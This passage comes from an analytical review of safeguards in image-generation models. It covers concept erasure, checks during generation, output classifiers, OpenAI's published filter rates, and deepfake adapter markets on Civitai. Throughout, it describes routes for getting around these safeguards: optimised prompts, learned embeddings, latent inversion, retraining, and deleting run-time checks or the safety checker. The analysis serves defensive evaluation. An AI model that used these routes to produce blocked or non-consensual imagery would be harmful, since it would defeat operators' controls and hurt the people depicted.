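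Adversarial training of the U-Net without the term that protects harmless prompts cut the attack success rate to 43.48%, but it degraded ordinary images, giving an FID of 26.48. Adding the term restored image quality but lost most of the protection, and the attack success rate rose to 64.79%. Zhang and colleagues achieved both robustness and image quality by training the text encoder instead.

They also varied how many layers of the encoder they trained. Protection against nudity kept improving as they trained more layers, but training only the first layer was enough for styles and objects.

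All of this rests on UnlearnDiffAtk, which can change only the text. Its prompts have to go through the encoder before they reach the denoiser, so the test favors an encoder edit. Zhang and colleagues also tried learned embeddings on the encoder version, and these recovered nudity 39.44% of the time. For Van Gogh and four objects, the rates were 24% to 48%, compared with 2% to 14% for UnlearnDiffAtk. But their comparison of the two modules includes only UnlearnDiffAtk, so it doesn't show whether the U-Net version would have held up better against embeddings or inverted images.

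### Giving both predictions the same target

VisualErase leaves the text encoder unchanged and trains the denoiser on pairs of pictures, one with the concept and one without. To erase Van Gogh's style, Xiang and colleagues made ten realistic versions of each of 100 pictures, using outlines and depth maps to preserve the layout of the scene. For Taylor Swift, they replaced the face in 50 pictures with an invented one. For nudity, they painted clothes onto the people in 109 pictures.

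Replacing the noisy original in VisualErase's target formula with α · original + σ · ε, where ε is the added noise, gives

target = ε + (α / σ) · (original − copy)

The first term is what any diffusion model learns to predict. The second term moves the picture from the original towards the copy, and it is zero wherever the two match. A pair that differs only in the face therefore trains the model to change the face and denoise the rest almost as usual. The second term's multiplier grows as the noise decreases, from 0.75 when α = 0.6 and σ = 0.8 to 1.33 when α = 0.8 and σ = 0.6.

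If the prompted and unconditional predictions both equal this target, the difference between them is zero, so the result is the target at any guidance scale, even with an empty prompt. The training also starts from noisy pictures of the concept, which closely resemble what the denoiser receives during inversion or when someone supplies a partly finished image.

A third term protects other content by training the edited model to match the original model's predictions on copies with added noise, sometimes with the prompt and sometimes without it. Because the copies also serve this purpose, the method needs no separate collection of harmless pictures.

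Xiang and colleagues tested the parts of this objective on Van Gogh's style. They trained the same layers each time and used TINA+, their text-free inversion test, to bring the style back.

| What the training covers | Recovery by inversion | FID |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (unedited model) | 76% | 14.0 |
| Prompted prediction only | 66% | 16.0 |
| Unconditional prediction only | 2% | 25.3 |
| Both predictions | 0% | 22.0 |
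| Both, plus the protective term | 0% | 14.7 |

Training only the prompted prediction barely helped, even though it changed both self-attention and cross-attention and used images as its target. The 66% result is close to those of ESD and AdvUnlearn in the same test. Moving an edit deeper into the denoiser evidently isn't enough if the training covers only the prompted prediction.

The unconditional prediction made nearly all the difference, but changing it is risky for ordinary pictures, since every guided step uses it. FID rose to 25.3 when the training covered that prediction alone. The protective term brought it almost back to the unedited model's level without reopening the inversion route. (This comparison has no column for optimised prompts, so it doesn't show how well the unconditional target alone would hold against text.)

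### Which layers to train

In a second set of runs, Xiang and colleagues kept the full objective and changed only which U-Net weights they updated. Of the studies covered here, these runs come closest to testing the effect of the safeguard's location alone.

| Weights trained | Number, in millions | Recovery by UnlearnDiffAtk | Recovery by inversion | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-attention keys and values | 19.2 | 2% | 46% | 21.1 |
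| All of cross-attention | 44.0 | 0% | 2% | 17.4 |
| Self-attention | 49.6 | 6% | 0% | 14.2 |
| All attention layers | 93.5 | 0% | 0% | 14.7 |
| Everything except cross-attention | 815.4 | 2% | 0% | 14.5 |
| All linear and convolution layers | 859.3 | 0% | 0% | 14.4 |

Location matters much more under inversion than in the prompt tests. Inversion gives 46% for keys and values and 0% for self-attention, a gap of 23 pictures in 50, which is much too large to be chance. In the prompt tests, the six versions range from 0% to 6%, a difference of only three pictures in 50, and editing keys and values, the smallest change, looks slightly better than editing self-attention.

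The 46% recovery rate fits how cross-attention works. With an empty prompt, the keys and values come from the same few text vectors, whatever the picture contains. Training can change what those vectors contribute, and this seems to have helped somewhat, since recovery was 76% in the unedited model. But only the queries can respond to a Van Gogh sky, because the layer computes them from the picture. Training the queries and output weights as well reduced recovery to 2%.

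The image quality results support the same conclusion. Editing the keys and values did the most damage to ordinary pictures, with an FID of 21.1, although it changed by far the fewest weights, plausibly because the training had to change the picture through layers that mostly carry text. Editing self-attention worked better and did less damage, but prompts still got through in three cases. Xiang and colleagues trained all the attention layers, which blocked the prompts in both tests.

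Zero in 50 cases is compatible with a true rate of up to about 6%. The best location for the safeguard also seems to depend on the concept. When Xiang and colleagues erased nudity, training all the attention layers left 6.8% recovery by inversion. Training everything except cross-attention cut this to 0.8%, but FID rose from 15.5 to 16.7. They chose to train only the tenth of those weights with the largest gradients under the erasure loss, which gave 0% recovery and an FID of 15.5. They appear to have picked that share after seeing the results on these same tests, so the 0% may slightly understate the true recovery rate.

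The nudity version changes no weights in the text pathway, yet it blocked ordinary and optimised prompts almost completely, as measured by the evaluator that requires recognisable anatomy. Evidently, a safeguard doesn't have to be in the text pathway to block prompts.

AdvUnlearn's conclusion about the U-Net holds for ESD's loss, which covers only prompted predictions. With a different objective, the U-Net can do about as well as the encoder against optimised prompts. Under UnlearnDiffAtk, VisualErase does slightly better according to the stricter evaluator, while AdvUnlearn does better according to NudeNet. With inverted images, VisualErase does far better under both evaluators. NudeNet flagged 19.5% of its cases, compared with 92.4% for AdvUnlearn.

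The seven attacks used to test VisualErase cover prompts, embeddings and inversion, but not further training or reference images supplied through an adapter. A Van Gogh edit takes about 14 minutes on one data-centre graphics card, not counting the time to make the picture pairs. That is quick for a developer, but a similarly short run of training can change the same weights again.

### Checks while the picture is forming

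A developer can also leave the model's weights unchanged and check the image while it is being generated. Checking earlier in the denoising process saves more computation, but less of the image is visible then.

IRECE, the add-on from *M-ErasureBench*, steps in once, about a fifth of the way through:

1. It feeds the name of the erased object to the cross-attention layers and adds up their attention maps, which show where in the picture the name has most effect.
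2. It marks every location above a threshold.
3. It replaces the marked part of the latent with fresh random noise and lets the edited model carry on.

The inverted noise no longer describes that part of the picture, so the model has to generate new content there. In the hardest test, with inversion on the edited model and an empty prompt, recovery fell from 92.9% to 35.1% for ESD, from 94.4% to 42.2% for Receler, and from 94.9% to about 54% for UCE. ESD's reduced rate is not far above its 26.5% with ordinary prompts. These figures are averages, and recovery varied widely between objects. With ESD and IRECE together, trucks came back in 9% of pictures and automobiles in 63%.

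The add-on contributes less where the edit is already active. When the prompt named the object, ESD's recovery fell only from about 57% to 44%, and for deer it rose slightly. (For Receler, the paper gives two different starting values for this prompt, 59.7% and 70.0%, so the size of the gain there is unclear.)

IRECE locates the object through the text pathway, which UCE edits. If the edited keys no longer tie the word "cat" to the cat in the picture, the mask may land in the wrong place, which could be one reason UCE gained least. IRECE also requires a name for each thing it should remove. Weng and colleagues tested it on inverted images, not on learned embeddings, and do not report how often it damages a picture that never contained the object. They show that a low threshold removes nearby content and a high one leaves traces behind.

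Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *InGuard*, a system from Alibaba, stop the run instead of repairing the picture. Their detector doesn't look at the noisy latent itself. Newer models predict a velocity v, the direction from noise to picture, and this gives an estimate of the finished latent at any point:

estimate = x_t + (1 − t) · v

where t runs from 0 for pure noise to 1 for the finished picture. The denoiser has already computed v, so the estimate costs almost nothing. An image classifier of 88.6 million parameters, adapted to read latents, then looks for pornography, gore and five cartoon characters.

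One experiment compared a classifier that ran after 44% to 50% of the denoising steps with the same kind of classifier on finished pictures. It used 10,000 prompts and five recent open-weight models, including Qwen-Image-2512 and FLUX.2-klein-base-9B. The early classifier's F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, was only 0.26 to 1.71 points lower. On Z-Image-Turbo, the early classifier caught 95.6% of the risky cases and stopped 9.4% of the harmless ones, compared with 95.5% and 8.8% for the classifier on finished pictures.

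The complete system adds a prompt classifier and a step called SAGE, which shifts the vectors of risky prompts away from unwanted concepts. It kept 97.9% to 98.8% of all requests safe, counting refusals as safe, and disturbed 2.6% to 4.5% of harmless requests. That last rate is lower than the detector's own 9.4%, probably because it leaves out requests with a risky prompt and a safe picture, where mistakes are most likely.

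In *InGuard*, the prompt classifier flagged 35% to 47% of the requests that would have produced a safe picture without any guard, since a risky description often yields nothing objectionable. SAGE, which works on text vectors alone, turned only 30% to 68% of the unsafe pictures into safe ones, depending on the model. Much of the system's 98% must therefore come from stopping requests, either at the prompt or partway through generation.

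Li and colleagues compared detectors on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium at a 5% false-alarm rate. Three detectors that examine only the prompt caught between 25% and 43% of unsafe requests, and three earlier ones that work during generation caught between 60% and 78%. Li and colleagues' own detector, which reads the denoiser's activations, caught 92%. The detectors also differ in training, so their position in the system may not explain the whole gap, and SafeGuider's good results suggest that a prompt classifier can do much better than the three tested here.

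A detector's input matters as much as its timing. The detector from Li and colleagues relies on the difference the prompt makes to the activations. If a user leaves the prompt empty and encodes the picture in the starting noise, there is no difference to detect, however explicit the picture is. InGuard's detector uses the picture itself as input, so it should also work on inverted noise and image prompts, although its designers tested only typed prompts. An operator who accepts partly finished images would have to make sure the check still runs, because such requests skip the early steps.

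Dhoot, Dhiman and colleagues (2026), in *GuardPaint*, try to repair an unsafe image rather than discard it. Near the end of denoising, their program decodes the unfinished latent, and an image classifier checks it for nudity and violence. If the classifier finds any, a second model repaints the suspicious area in five ways. The program scores these candidates for safety, visual quality and fit with the prompt, then returns the best one to the denoising process.

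The classifier passed 97% of the safe pictures in its test set, but it recognised only 78% of those with nudity and 89% of those with violence. The system also fails open, continuing generation with the unsafe picture if none of the five repairs scores well enough. Dhoot and colleagues describe this as a guard against making pictures worse, which makes sense for an art tool, but an operator would probably prefer a refusal.

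GuardPaint was tested on prompts from five published programs for bypassing safeguards. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, it reduced SneakyPrompt's success rate from 7.00% to 1.79%. On the transformer-based FLUX.1-dev, the rate fell only from 8.25% to 6.99%, and the denoiser sometimes partly overrode the repair and left a blur. The starting rates come from an earlier benchmark and were so low that they left little room for improvement. A repair takes 7 to 8 seconds per checked step on the older models and about 20 seconds on FLUX.1-dev.

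| Check | What it examines | Inputs tested | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| IRECE | Attention to the object's name | Inverted images | No figure |
| Detector from Li and colleagues | Activations with and without the prompt | Typed prompts | Set to 5% |
| InGuard's detector | Estimated picture, about halfway | Typed prompts | 9.4% on Z-Image-Turbo |
| GuardPaint | Decoded picture, near the end | Typed prompts | 3% of safe test pictures |
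| InGuard's comparison classifier | Finished picture | Typed prompts | 8.8% on Z-Image-Turbo |

The false-alarm rates come from different sets of pictures and prompts, so they can't be used to rank the methods. InGuard's rates are high partly because its harmless prompts include near misses, such as a round blue robot that resembles Doraemon.

All five checks are code that runs beside the model and leaves its weights unchanged. InGuard's check, for example, attaches to the software that schedules the denoising steps. Anyone who runs that software can delete the call to the check, and the model then works as it did before.

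### Checks on the finished picture

A classifier on the finished picture can cover every route at once, because they all end in pixels.

There is more evidence for this than the table suggests. Nearly all the recovery rates for embeddings, inversion and retraining come from running an automatic detector on finished pictures. *M-ErasureBench* counts an airplane as recovered when an object detector detects one in the picture, so an output check with the same detector would have stopped that picture. Those experiments don't show how many recovered pictures the detector missed, or whether someone could make pictures that people recognise but the detector doesn't.

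How well the check works depends on the concept it has to detect. Nudity has several ready-made detectors, though they give widely different results, and other concepts are harder to detect. Xiang and colleagues wanted to measure how well VisualErase removes the tench, a freshwater fish, but decided against calculating a percentage because the standard classifier also detected a tench in fishing scenes, blurred objects and pictures of other fish. Their celebrity detector identified Taylor Swift in eight pictures where the researchers saw no resemblance to her. An artist's style may be harder still, since their style classifier recognised Van Gogh in only 76% of the pictures that the unedited model generated when asked for his style.

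Checks can also refuse requests they should allow. While preparing their training pairs in September 2026, Xiang and colleagues asked a hosted GPT-based image service to make the person in a photograph of Taylor Swift unrecognisable. The service's output check blocked the result. When they reworded the request, the input check rejected it because it involved a public figure, even though the edit was meant to remove her likeness.

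An output check also uses all the computation needed to generate a picture before blocking it. InGuard's early detector avoids at least half of that computation. The two can be used together, with the early detector catching most cases and the output check catching unsafe content that appears later in generation.

### Transformer-based models

Researchers have tested the run-time checks on current generators, most of them transformers, but the comparisons of where to train the weights come from Stable Diffusion 1.4, a U-Net from 2022. Zhang and colleagues compared training the encoder with training the U-Net only for nudity, and the full set of VisualErase ablations covers only one painter. The best layers to train differ between Van Gogh and nudity, so neither result is a reliable general guide to where a model represents concepts.

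Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Uni-AdaVD* that many erasure methods designed for the U-Net can't be applied directly to newer models. Some of the older logic still applies to joint attention, though, because the values carry most of the content, as they do in Stable Diffusion 1.4. When the researchers generated a cat and a dog in FLUX and exchanged the attention values between the two, one animal turned into the other. Exchanging the keys changed much less.

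Which tokens to edit also depends on the text encoder. CLIP processes text from left to right, so each token's vector can draw only on the tokens before it. In Stable Diffusion 1.4, blanking the values of the content words removed Snoopy, but blanking those of the end markers, which carry information from the whole prompt, worked better for nudity. FLUX's T5 encoder lets every token draw on every other, and blanking either group didn't reliably remove the concept because the remaining tokens still carried it. An edit aimed at one word is therefore likely to leave more of the concept in place in a T5-based model.

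Uni-AdaVD removes the unwanted direction from the values during generation and leaves the weights unchanged. It changes only the text tokens' values, to protect the rest of the picture, so in an editing model it would leave the values from a reference image unchanged, much as those values bypass an edit to W_V in the older design. Zhou and colleagues claim strong robustness, but the attacks they name are adversarial prompts.

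Their survey of other methods for transformers includes DVE, which acts further from the text. DVE also works during generation. It takes the difference between the velocities for the unwanted concept and a harmless substitute, and removes that component from the velocity the model is about to follow. Every input affects the picture through the velocity, so this correction could in principle also reach content from a reference image. EraseAnything, by contrast, trains LoRA adapters and adds a penalty based on attention maps.

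VisualErase's target would be easy to rewrite for these models. Setting InGuard's formula for the estimated picture equal to the clean copy gives

target velocity = (copy − x_t) / (1 − t)

and a developer could train the predictions with and without a prompt towards it, as before. The choice of layers is the harder part. Self-attention did well in Stable Diffusion 1.4 because it handles the picture without the text, and a single-stream model such as Z-Image has no layer like that in its main stack. Z-Erase's approach of editing only the text tokens wouldn't help here, because a VisualErase-style edit has to change how the image tokens behave.

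## Safeguards in hosted services and downloadable models

People make about 4 billion images a week with OpenAI's generator, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026), published on 4 November. Outsiders can't examine that model's weights or repeat the erasure tests on it, so most of the public evidence is the company's own results. Anyone can examine a downloadable model's files, but no operator sees what people make with it, so researchers instead count what people upload to sharing sites.

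### OpenAI's published results

OpenAI describes its safeguards in system cards, which it publishes alongside new models. According to the *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026), classifiers first check the request and can refuse it. A second model then checks the text and any uploaded pictures before generation, and the finished picture before the user sees it.

OpenAI measured the prompt check and the check on finished pictures separately. It generated pictures from prompts written to break its rules, and an automated grader judged each picture by a consensus of ten verdicts. OpenAI then counted how many of the bad pictures each check would have caught.

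| | Instant mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Judged to break the rules | 685 (22.0%) | 464 (6.7%) |
| Of those, caught by the picture check | 598 (87.3%) | 357 (76.9%) |
| Of those, caught by the prompt check | 529 (77.2%) | 222 (47.8%) |
| Of those, caught by at least one | 658 (96.1%) | 406 (87.5%) |
| Of those, missed by both | 27 (3.9%) | 58 (12.5%) |

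The picture check caught more than the prompt check in both modes, but each caught some bad pictures that the other missed. In instant mode, the prompt check missed 156 of the bad pictures, and the picture check caught 129 of those. The picture check missed 87, and the prompt check caught 60 of those. Both checks missed the other 27. If they failed independently, both would miss about 20, so some requests seem to be hard for both.

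In thinking mode, the model reasons before it generates an image, and OpenAI trained it to turn harmful requests into safe ones. It produced far fewer harmful images than in instant mode, but the checks caught a smaller share of them, perhaps because the model had already avoided the obvious cases. These effects nearly cancelled out, with 0.87% of attempts producing an undetected harmful image in instant mode and 0.84% in thinking mode.

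OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* reports results for the system as a whole, broken down by subject. The table shows some of the results for GPT-Image-2.5-Sunburst, one of the two models behind ChatGPT Images 2.5. I calculated the last column from the two before it.

| Subject of the prompt | Safe picture | Blocked | Unsafe picture shown | Blocked, as a share of blocked and shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
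| All | 77.0% | 21.9% | 1.09% | 95% |
| Sexual | 10.4% | 89.1% | 0.52% | 99% |
| Hate | 87.7% | 11.9% | 0.36% | 97% |
| Violence and gore | 83.1% | 16.3% | 0.64% | 96% |
| Self-harm | 76.6% | 22.3% | 1.13% | 95% |
| Wrongdoing | 86.9% | 10.2% | 2.86% | 78% |

Sexual prompts rarely led to a safe picture, so the system depends on blocking them. The model usually produced an acceptable picture for prompts about hate and violence. Blocking worked worst for wrongdoing, which may be harder to recognise in a picture than nudity.

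Some of these differences are based on very few pictures. The share of sexual prompts that led to an unsafe picture fell from 2.07% with Images 2.0 to 0.52%. These percentages are consistent with a drop from four unsafe pictures to one in a set of 193 prompts. OpenAI notes that none of the reported changes in unsafe pictures is statistically significant.

The overall rate also depends on the test. The newer card gives a rate of 1.64% for Images 2.0, nearly twice the 0.87% in that model's own card. For both cards, OpenAI wrote the prompts, ran the checks and relied on automatic grading. If the grader misses the same kinds of unsafe picture as the picture check, those pictures count as safe.

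Because the test prompts were meant to produce unsafe images, the failure rate doesn't apply to ordinary use. Suppose one request in 10,000 resembled the test prompts. At 4 billion images a week, that would be 400,000 requests, and about 4,400 unsafe pictures would get through at a failure rate of 1.09%. The cards don't include the real proportion of such requests.

Neither card includes the rate at which the system refuses harmless requests. That figure matters because a system that refused every request would get a perfect score for blocking unsafe pictures in both cards. OpenAI has treated such refusals as a problem. In *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities*, written when the company launched image generation in GPT-4o, its head of model behaviour described a move away from "blanket refusals in sensitive areas" towards preventing real-world harm.

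The cards also have no separate result for uploaded pictures. OpenAI checks uploads, and the 2.5 card describes an added analysis of the picture and prompt together to catch malicious edits. That card puts "image-based requests" in a mixed category with religious satire, attempts to get round the rules and several other things. Sunburst showed an unsafe picture for 1.64% of the prompts in this category, but this is weak evidence about uploads in particular. Yang and colleagues' outside test of an earlier OpenAI model provides better evidence, and it found weak screening of uploads.

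### Inputs that a hosted service leaves out

OpenAI's cards describe two kinds of input to the generator, text and images. Because users can't supply anything else, they can't bypass the safeguards through learned embeddings, latent inversion or replacement encoders, and OpenAI doesn't have to detect such attempts.

Some of the routes may not exist in a given model. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (2025) introduced a generator that could take pictures as input and transform them. The addendum describes it as an autoregressive model, which builds its output piece by piece, rather than a diffusion model like DALL·E. A purely autoregressive generator has no noisy starting grid for a user to choose.

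An uploaded picture can have much the same effect as a learned embedding, so leaving out embeddings makes the checks on uploads and finished pictures more important.

A hosted service can also reopen a route by choosing to offer models made for restricted content. *Monet* (Wang, Xu and Lin, 2026) searched eight model-sharing sites for models advertised for purposes that the sites' own rules restrict, then looked for the same models at two commercial services that run image generators for paying customers. It found 3,930 matches, nearly all at one of the two services. Customers of such a service can use an adapter made for explicit pictures without downloading anything. The number of matches doesn't show how often customers use these models, and the services don't publish usage figures.

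The service runs the software, so it could check every finished picture, whichever adapter the customer selects. Wang and colleagues recommend this kind of control because a model's developer can't switch it off.

### Grok's edits of real people

In early 2026, users of Grok, the AI system from Elon Musk's company xAI, used it to edit photographs of real people into sexualised images. They supplied only a photograph and an instruction, the usual inputs to a hosted editor, and needed no adapter, learned embedding or access to the weights.

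As in the inpainting test with ACE, the photograph in such a request can be harmless. The harm comes from the instruction and who the photograph shows, so a safeguard has to consider both together or examine the generated image. Nudity detectors alone may not be enough, because an image can sexualise someone who is still partly dressed.

The edited pictures prove that the system as a whole allowed them, but they can't show whether a check failed, had too lenient a threshold, or didn't exist. The operator may also have deliberately permitted some of these edits. Each explanation requires a different repair, and telling them apart would need access to the system's design or logs.

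*How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026), a paper on the technologies behind non-consensual intimate images, cites an NBC News report about a letter which says that Apple threatened to remove xAI's Grok from its App Store over sexualised deepfakes. An app store can pressure a hosted service this way, but it has no such power over a model already on someone's computer.

### Safeguards that come with a download

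Some open-weight models, such as Stable Diffusion 1.4, come with a separate safety checker. Even if the licence requires people to keep the checker, they can still run the model without it.

Of the restricted-purpose models that Wang and colleagues collected, 1,141 were complete models rather than adapters. Only 45 of these, or about 4%, included the standard Safety Checker, and eight of the 45 came with instructions for turning it off.

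These models were advertised for content that the checker is largely meant to block, so the 4% can't be generalized to all downloadable models. A missing checker also doesn't prove that anyone removed it, since people can share a model's weights without the surrounding software. Still, the count shows that developers can't rely much on a detachable check once others share modified copies.

The other 22,806 models, about 95% of the collection, were LoRA adapters. Any check on these has to come from the software that runs them with a base model.

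The choice of base model also matters for the laboratory evidence, most of which comes from Stable Diffusion 1.4. Of the models with a listed base, only about 22% used the first or second generation of Stable Diffusion, while Illustrious and Pony, two families derived from SDXL, accounted for 57%. Wang and colleagues count the first and second generations together, so their figures can't show whether people avoided version 2.1 because its training data was filtered.

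In a small test, they compared 170 of these models with 18 base models on 34 harmful prompts, using a vision-language model to score the pictures for harmfulness from 1 to 5. The average score was 3.42 on prompts that matched a model's advertised purpose, compared with 3.07 for the base models. Adding the special words that many developers recommend raised the average to 3.49.

The increase is modest because the base models already produced fairly harmful pictures. This suggests many of the adapters specialise an existing ability rather than restore a missing one. But an average over such varied prompts could hide larger effects. For example, a general harmfulness score won't measure well the effect of an adapter that makes a particular private person recognisable.

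### Counting adapters of real people

In *Deepfakes on Demand*, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) studied models made to imitate identifiable people. They first collected every model that uploaders to Civitai had labelled "Celebrity" up to December 2024. They found 34,439 models with nearly 15 million downloads in total, and 80% of the models carried the LoRA label.

Some of the models labeled "Celebrity" imitated people who weren't celebrities. More than 1,000 of the models had labels that referred to Instagram, and one of them imitated a person with fewer than 10,000 followers there. Training such an adapter can take as few as 20 pictures and about 15 minutes, so the person doesn't need to be famous enough to appear in the original training data. Erasing well-known names from the base model therefore wouldn't protect most of these people.

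Hawkins and colleagues read the names and descriptions of 15,349 variants of Stable Diffusion and Flux on Civitai and Hugging Face, another large model-sharing site.

| Models made to imitate a real person | Hugging Face | Civitai |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion variants | 11 of 3,872 (0.3%) | 799 of 7,119 (11%) |
| Flux variants | 186 of 1,286 (14.5%) | 1,085 of 3,072 (35%) |

About 96% of these models imitated women. The two columns aren't strictly comparable, because the researchers limited the Civitai sample to LoRAs and set a different minimum download count for each site. But the difference between Stable Diffusion and Flux appears on both sites. Flux came out in August 2024, and by December, 44.3% of the new Flux LoRAs on Civitai imitated a real person.

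For ethical reasons, Hawkins and colleagues didn't generate any pictures with the models, so their evidence concerns what people offered and downloaded. One download might lead to thousands of pictures or to none, and many of the models may have had nonsexual uses. About 14.5% of the "Celebrity" models carried the label "sexy", and very few had an openly explicit one. Civitai's rules gave uploaders a reason to be discreet, so the labels could understate sexual use.

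People who can't train an adapter can pay someone else to do it. On Civitai, users can post "bounties", which offer a reward for a particular picture or model. Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer (2026), in *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes*, collected 4,847 public bounty requests dating from October 2023 to January 2025. Of these, 2,984 (62%) were for LoRAs and another 30% were for pictures. Learned embeddings, videos, datasets and miscellaneous requests together made up about 5%.

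This is some of the best evidence on which routes people use. Researchers have tested embeddings thoroughly, but people in this marketplace overwhelmingly wanted adapters. Wang and colleagues collected only complete models and LoRAs, so their data can't confirm the pattern. Latent inversion produces nothing to upload, so these counts can't measure how common it is.

Ghosh and colleagues confirmed that 323 of the requests concerned real people, and 289 of those concerned women. Only 24 were sexually explicit by their measure. Explicit requests of all kinds made up 48% of the total. Explicit content was also common in the pictures people posted. *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (2025), which covers more than 40 million pictures on Civitai, cites an earlier study in which the explicit share rose from 56% in October 2023 to 73% in April 2024.

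### What happened when Civitai changed its rules

At the time of Hawkins and colleagues' study, Hugging Face banned content published without the consent of the people it represents. Civitai banned suggestive pictures of real people but allowed models that imitated them. An uploader could therefore comply by choosing modest example pictures, even if the model could produce suggestive ones. Judging a model by its example pictures has much the same problem as filtering a request by its wording.

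Civitai tightened its rules in stages, and in August 2024 it banned bounties that asked for real people. Ghosh and colleagues found that such requests continued and were still on the site when they wrote their paper. Civitai also had a standard notice for requests involving a real person, which limited the use of that person's likeness to inoffensive, non-commercial pictures. The notice appeared on 85.6% of the ordinary requests but only 58.3% (14 of 24) of the explicit ones.

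On 23 April 2025, Civitai introduced stricter content rules for the whole site. The next day, there was a surge of restricted-purpose models on CivArchive, which indexes models from elsewhere and publishes no content policy. Wang and colleagues call this a mass migration, but the data fit a rush to preserve copies better than developers leaving Civitai. Every model they found on CivArchive was a copy of, or a reference to, a model from elsewhere, and the number of new restricted-purpose models on Civitai hardly changed, from 451 in April to 446 in May.

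Copies made removals less effective. By May 2026, Civitai had taken down 997 of the models that CivArchive listed, about 12% of its total in the study, but people could still get them through CivArchive. Across all eight sites, about 41% of the restricted-purpose models were copies that one site had made from another. Wang and colleagues suggest that sites should share digital fingerprints of the files they remove. This would catch exact copies, but even a little further training changes the file and therefore its fingerprint.

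In May 2025, Civitai extended its ban on depicting real people from bounties to the rest of the site. A year later, Wang and colleagues found 935 models of real people across all eight sites, far fewer than the 34,439 that Hawkins and colleagues had found on Civitai alone. The ban may not account for the whole difference, because the two studies used very different methods. Hawkins and colleagues collected everything with one label, while Wang and colleagues searched for 99 words connected with harmful uses and then had GPT-5 classify the results. That search could easily miss an adapter with only a person's name in its title.

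Their collection is also broader than "harmful" suggests, because it includes anything that at least one of the sites restricts. 38% of the models fall under intellectual property infringement, and others merely produce suggestive poses. Different versions and copies of a model are counted separately. Two experts checked a sample of the classifier's labels and found about 12% of them wrong. The total of 23,947 is therefore a count of files advertised for restricted uses, not of abusive tools or the people using them.

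These studies also can't show whether a text-pathway edit would have stopped any of this, because they record what people shared, not which safeguards the base models contained or which ones an adapter had to overcome. Testing this would require running popular adapters on copies of the same base model with and without the edit, and comparing the images.
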